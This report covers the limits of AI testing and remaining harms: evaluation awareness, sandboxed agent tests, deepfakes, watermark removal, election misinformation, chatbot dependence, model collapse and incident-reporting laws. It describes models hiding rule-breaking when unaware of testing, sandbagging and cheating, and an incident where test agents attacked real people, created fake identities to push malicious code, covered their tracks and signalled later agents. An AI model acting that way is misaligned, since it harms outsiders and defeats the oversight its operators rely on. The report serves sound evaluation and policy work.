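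Testing for some harms can itself be a crime. In Britain it is illegal to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic one made with a computer. A developer that tested whether its image generator could produce such images would break the law if the generator produced one. Even a well-intentioned test would create a file that someone could leak.

In November 2025 the British government proposed changing this with an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. Authorised testers could also examine safeguards against extreme pornography and against intimate images made without consent. The government promised to set up a group of experts to design protections against leaks and look after the testers' wellbeing. The Internet Watch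 Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, had reported 426 cases of AI-generated material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

A developer without such permission can test only indirectly. It can check whether the model produces sexual images of adults and whether it can depict children, and infer that a model with both abilities might combine them. It can also search its training data for known abuse images and remove them. These steps are worthwhile, but they don't show whether the finished safeguards work, so a red team may have the least direct evidence about a harm that almost everyone agrees is among the worst.

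According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), companies' terms of service often prohibit the behaviour that outside testers need to imitate. A researcher who tests a chatbot by asking for help with fraud may be mistaken for a fraudster and lose access. The paper calls for companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Many software companies have long made similar promises to security researchers.

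### When a model recognises a test

A test is informative only if the system behaves the same way outside it. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. Language models can also detect signs of a test, even if nobody programmed them to.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. An agent can also investigate its surroundings. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a closed test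 environment identified the Institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite measures to prevent this.

A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied models that sometimes broke rules and concealed it. A model did this less often when the researchers made it more aware that it was being tested, and more often when they made it less aware. A developer that saw only the test results would have underestimated how often the model secretly broke rules when it was less aware of being tested.

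The problem is probably less serious for jailbreaks. If a model refuses a dangerous request because the wording resembles a test, it will also refuse a criminal who uses the same wording. The problem matters more for agents that work alone for hours on tasks that look nothing like a test, since people need to know how the model ordinarily behaves in that setting.

Models might also hide their capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but by December 2025 it had not seen a model do so unprompted. It has since found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 post. Cheating, where a model finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut, can instead make the model look more capable than it is.

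### When a test harms outsiders

Testing a chatbot produces text that testers can keep to themselves, but an agent can act on the outside world, so testing one may affect people who never agreed to take part. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how this happened in one of the institute's evaluations in July 2026.

The Institute had asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it gave them internet access and used versions without the developers' usual filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents went outside the limits of the exercise and took a total of 19 actions targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

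In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the Institute noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected traffic through a network that hides where data comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but the Institute says that in several cases this depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

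The Institute gives several causes. It had not told the agents to stay away from outsiders because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. This figure is a poor guide to how often the model would take such actions elsewhere, because the settings were unusual and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

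It is also unclear what the model took to be real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Here, the model seems to have behaved worse when it believed it was being tested, the reverse of what Schoen and colleagues found. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model appears to think the situation is simulated.

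Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. One of the four incidents took place in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies also reported that models had left test environments during the summer and hacked real organisations or websites.

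American security agencies and the Commerce Department's AI centre responded in October with voluntary guidance. It recommends stricter technical controls on test environments, outside auditors, and rules for when to shut down a test. It also advises testers to use AI for red-teaming only where actions outside the agreed limits could not harm critical systems. This restricts automation, the main way to make the millions of attempts needed to find rare failures.

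The guidance warns against relying on AI alone to watch the models under test. CyberScoop reports that the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, told Congress that companies do almost exactly this because there is so much data. Anthropic's search for further incidents, for example, began with about 481 million transcripts, which a first scan for signs of internet access reduced to 9.2 million. Anthropic used Claude rather than a person to read these. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 400 years of full-time work.

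A block on outgoing connections works without anyone having to read transcripts or trust the model. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The Institute now requires its evaluators to justify internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can stop an action while a test is running. Blocking connections makes a test somewhat less realistic, because a criminal's agent would have the whole internet available. An agent without it may fail at an attack it could carry out elsewhere.

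## Which harms remain after all three practices have been applied?

Some harms remain possible even after a company has minimised the data behind its chatbot and image generator, assessed their likely impact and red-teamed both. A stranger can use other software to make a fake sexual image, the chatbot can give a voter the wrong deadline, a lonely user can come to depend on it, and the web can fill up with machine-written text. Further measures are meant to reduce each of these harms, but the evidence is much better for some measures than for others.

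### Sexual deepfakes and impersonation

The three practices can help reduce the harm done with a company's own image generator. Keeping sexual images out of the training data makes the generator worse at producing them. An impact assessment can cover people who never use the product, and red-teamers can check whether the generator will undress someone in an uploaded photograph. If X had taken these steps with Grok, its users might have made far fewer such images.

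A developer's use of the three practices has no effect on a model that another developer has released openly. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 35,000 downloadable versions of image models that people had adapted to depict particular individuals, 96% of them women. Adapting a model can take as few as 20 pictures of the victim and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Users had downloaded the adapted versions almost 15 million times, and the original developer cannot recall those copies.

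Provenance marking is supposed to help once fake content is circulating. A developer can attach a signed record to a file stating which program made it, or hide a watermark in the pixels or sound for software to detect later. Fernandez and colleagues' *The Stable Signature* (2023), for example, hides a 48-bit code in each image. The detector reads 48 bits from a picture and compares them with the developer's code. An unmarked picture matches about half of them by chance. If the detector requires at least 41 matches, it will wrongly flag only about one in 3.2 million unmarked pictures. But an attacker can remove the mark without knowing the code, by making small changes to the image that bring the number of matches below 41.

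EPIC told NIST in 2024 that some of the most popular watermarks were not durable enough to rely on. It cited University of Maryland researchers who had removed watermarks and inserted false ones, which would let someone pass off a real photograph as AI-generated. EPIC still supported watermarking as an imperfect form of transparency, and wanted NIST to list the limits of each technique next to its description.

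Later tests mostly support these doubts. Shamshad and colleagues' *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* describes an attack that removed about 96% of the competition's watermarks with little visible damage to the images. Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) presents an attack that needs no access to the detector and reduced detection of even the sturdiest watermarks tested to at most 43%. Users of an open model may not need an attack. Fernandez and colleagues note that anyone could switch off the watermark in Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by disabling one line of code. Their own method builds the watermark into the model, which makes removal harder but not impossible.

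Even if a mark survives, viewers may never learn of it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a signed record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. Warnings also don't always work. In Clark and Lewandowsky's (2026) *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, many participants still relied on a fake video confession to a crime or other wrongdoing after reading that it was fake. A label helps the victim of a sexual image even less, because the image is humiliating whether or not viewers believe it. A mother who gets a call in her son's cloned voice hears no label, and would do better to hang up and ring him.

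Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act nevertheless requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and older systems had until 2 December 2026. The marks have to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. Practical guidance for companies came out in June (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Deployers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the duty doesn't cover many of the people who make fake sexual images.

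A new ban deals with sexual images more directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added it to the AI Act in July. Since 2 December, the ban has prohibited the sale or use of AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, according to the wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). It also covers child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than twice the maximum for failing to mark content. Providers may still sell systems with adequate technical safeguards against such images, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*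 (2026) confirms.

The ban should work best against companies that openly sell "nudifying" apps, because a regulator can find and fine them. It will be much harder to enforce against an anonymous person who shares an adapted model. The US Take It Down Act instead puts a duty on platforms, which since May 2026 have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. This helps regardless of which software made the image, but only after someone has published it and the victim has found it.

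### Everyday error

Data minimisation does little to prevent wrong answers, since a model trained on clean data can still confabulate. An impact assessment can list a missed voting deadline as a possible harm, and red-teamers may find a few examples, but neither practice measures how often ordinary questions get wrong answers. That requires routine accuracy testing, which EPIC also recommended and which closely resembles how a lender checks a credit model.

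The American midterm elections of 2026 suited such tests well, because questions about how to vote have official answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

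NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) includes replies from Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic said part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had found comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested five of its six models through developer interfaces, and warns that these may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. But if the nonprofit's reply is correct, the interface doesn't explain much of Claude's error rate. Anthropic could settle the matter by asking the product that voters use the same questions and publishing the answers.

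The test by de la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue shows what good accuracy testing involves. Before grading, they used official sources to write a full answer to each question, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model compared every response with these answers, and seven analysts then graded the responses by hand. Of 900 responses in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. The last figure is close to Gardner's. The researchers chose ten states partly for recent changes to voting rules, so their error rates may be higher than the national ones. They asked each question only once per model and language.

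When asked leading questions built on false claims, for example about voting by noncitizens, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time. A red team that tried only such questions might have concluded that all six models answered election questions well, although nearly three in ten answers to ordinary questions had a fault.

Ordinary questions about elections also appear far more common than attempts at abuse. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates, from 250,000 conversations in one week, that 0.51% of American conversations on its consumer app were about elections or voting and about 0.002% broke its election rules. The second figure is rough, because 0.002% of 250,000 is only five conversations.

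Test results in one language may not apply to another. In the June test, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. In Gardner's test, 32% of the voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Headline error rates are hard to compare over time. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections in May. Gardner found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers across all questions, including those about candidates' backgrounds and policies. The chatbots, questions and definitions of error all differed, so the lower figure is not evidence of progress. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*,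 Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring instead of occasional studies. This would be useful for voting information, because an answer that was correct at launch becomes wrong when a state changes its deadline.

Accuracy testing carries over well from predictive AI when a question has an official answer, but it is much less useful for a question such as "Should I leave my husband?"

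### Dependence and distress in long conversations

Emotional dependence on a chatbot can remain a risk after all three practices, because it can develop over months of replies that each look acceptable, and most tests last minutes or hours. An impact assessment can identify this risk, as the fifth version of Snap's did, and a red team can check how a chatbot answers someone who mentions suicide. Keeping chats only briefly limits what a leak would expose.

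On 14 October 2026, eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports their allegation that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. In the complaints, the states also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The states still have to prove their claims, including that ChatGPT contributed to the harm.

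OpenAI had already acknowledged part of the problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), where it wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Longer conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If 99.9% of replies to a vulnerable person are appropriate, the chance of at least one bad reply in 500 is about 39%.

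Monitoring after release can detect problems that earlier tests miss. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the results of OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

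Researchers can also monitor use without reading individual chats. Phang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Signs of emotional engagement were concentrated in a small group of heavy users, which an average over all users would have hidden.

A related four-week trial, Fang and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more.

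In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations. These figures, from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, suggest that monitoring can lead to better replies, but they don't show whether users were better off. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement without access to its chats.

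Monitoring of this kind also conflicts with data minimisation. A provider that deletes every chat after a day protects its users' privacy but can't see that someone has talked to the chatbot for six hours a day since March. It could discard the text and keep a daily count of minutes, which would reveal heavy use but not whether the chatbot was reinforcing a delusion.

### The shared supply of information

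Data minimisation can keep poor synthetic text out of one developer's training data, and impact assessments and red-teaming can improve what that developer's model produces. None of the three practices limits the total amount of synthetic text on the web. In its June filing, EPIC called the resulting damage "data degradation" and divided it into two risks: people find it harder to locate reliable information, and later models perform worse because they learn from the output of earlier ones.

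The evidence on the first risk is mixed. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the search marketing company Graphite used an AI detector to classify 65,000 English-language articles. It estimated that AI wrote about half of new articles by late 2024 and that the share then levelled off. In a companion study, however, it found that people had written 86% of the articles in Google's search results. Search engines may therefore filter out much of the synthetic text, though these estimates depend on the detector's accuracy.

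The second risk is model collapse. Suppose 1% of human writing is about a rare topic and a model learns from a sample of 100 documents. The sample has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing nothing on that topic. In that case, the model never writes about it, so a successor trained only on the model's output can't learn about it either. Real training sets are far larger, but the same process can slowly remove rare facts, unusual styles and minority languages, while errors accumulate.

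EPIC wrote that generative systems "tend to fall apart when trained on synthetic content". It relied on a 2023 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, *The Curse of Recursion*, which called this collapse inevitable even under almost ideal conditions. In the published version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), the researchers trained each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. But when the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

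Later work found that the result depends heavily on whether synthetic data replaces real data or joins it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) analysed both cases in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, using a simple statistical model. Let E be the error that comes from learning from one finite, noisy batch of data. If each new batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after n generations the total is

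n × E

If each batch instead joins all the earlier data, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/n². The total is then at most

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < (π²/6) × E ≈ 1.64 × E

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times as large with replacement, but only about 64% larger with accumulation. Experiments with small language models, image generators and molecule generators showed the same pattern.

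Data on the web accumulates more than it gets replaced, since new pages don't delete old books and archives. But the accumulation scenario also assumes that developers can keep training on ever more data. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) fixed the size of each training set and drew it from all the data so far, and performance got worse slowly instead of collapsing. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*. In their theoretical setting, poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, even if it makes up only 1% of that set.

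These results disagree less than they seem to, because "collapse" means different things in different papers. It can mean that a model stops improving, which is a commercial disappointment, or that it becomes useless, for example by writing about jackrabbits when asked about churches. EPIC predicts the second kind, which seems too strong for developers who keep their human-written data and filter the rest. Many developers now use synthetic text on purpose. Synthetic data was the largest source of training text for Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024.

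EPIC's related worry about new entrants is more convincing. A company that collected much of the web before 2022 has a large archive of almost entirely human text, while a newcomer has to do its own sorting of human from synthetic text. Reliable provenance marks would make this sorting easier, and most companies that publish ordinary AI text have little reason to remove them.

### Who has to report an incident

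Incident reporting is supposed to reveal harms that earlier checks missed, so that the developer can correct them and others can learn from them. The EU and two American states have created reporting duties specifically for AI.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious damage to property or the environment | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
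| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days for an initial report under the Code of Practice) |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents", including catastrophic harm and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
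| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | How often they referred users to crisis services | Yearly from July 2027 |

The first duty will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the delayed rules for listed high-risk systems start to apply.

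Most of the harms discussed above would not trigger a report. Answering a voter's question does not make a chatbot a high-risk system, even if it gives the wrong date, and the mistake is far too small for California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. If a user dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, the developer of a systemic-risk model may have to report the death in the EU. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the death is neither a catastrophe nor the result of a stolen or uncontrolled model. SB 243 will at least produce yearly counts of crisis referrals, but a high count could mean either that many users are in distress or that the chatbot detects distress well.

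Someone who makes sexual images with a downloaded model has nobody to report it to and doesn't want to report it. Damage to the web happens gradually rather than on a particular date. Public incident databases also tend to miss this kind of harm, as Li and colleagues warned.

At its May 2026 workshop, NIST discussed what should happen before and after an incident report. One presentation, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes formal notification to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Companies could use this exchange to warn one another about a weakness before it hurts anyone.

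In its November summary, NIST lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing incident information as areas that need further work, along with new resources to help model developers prepare. It also plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Collecting evidence is a particular problem with chatbots because investigators may need the conversation, the version of the model and its hidden instructions. The deployer may have deleted the conversation, and the developer may have replaced that version of the model.

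NIST's *AI Incident Management*, another set of slides from the workshop, proposes two initial projects. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems, and the other would recommend how to respond when AI malfunctions or people misuse it. The second would focus on harm to national security and public safety, so it might cover a chatbot that helps someone plan an attack but probably not one that gives voters the wrong deadline.
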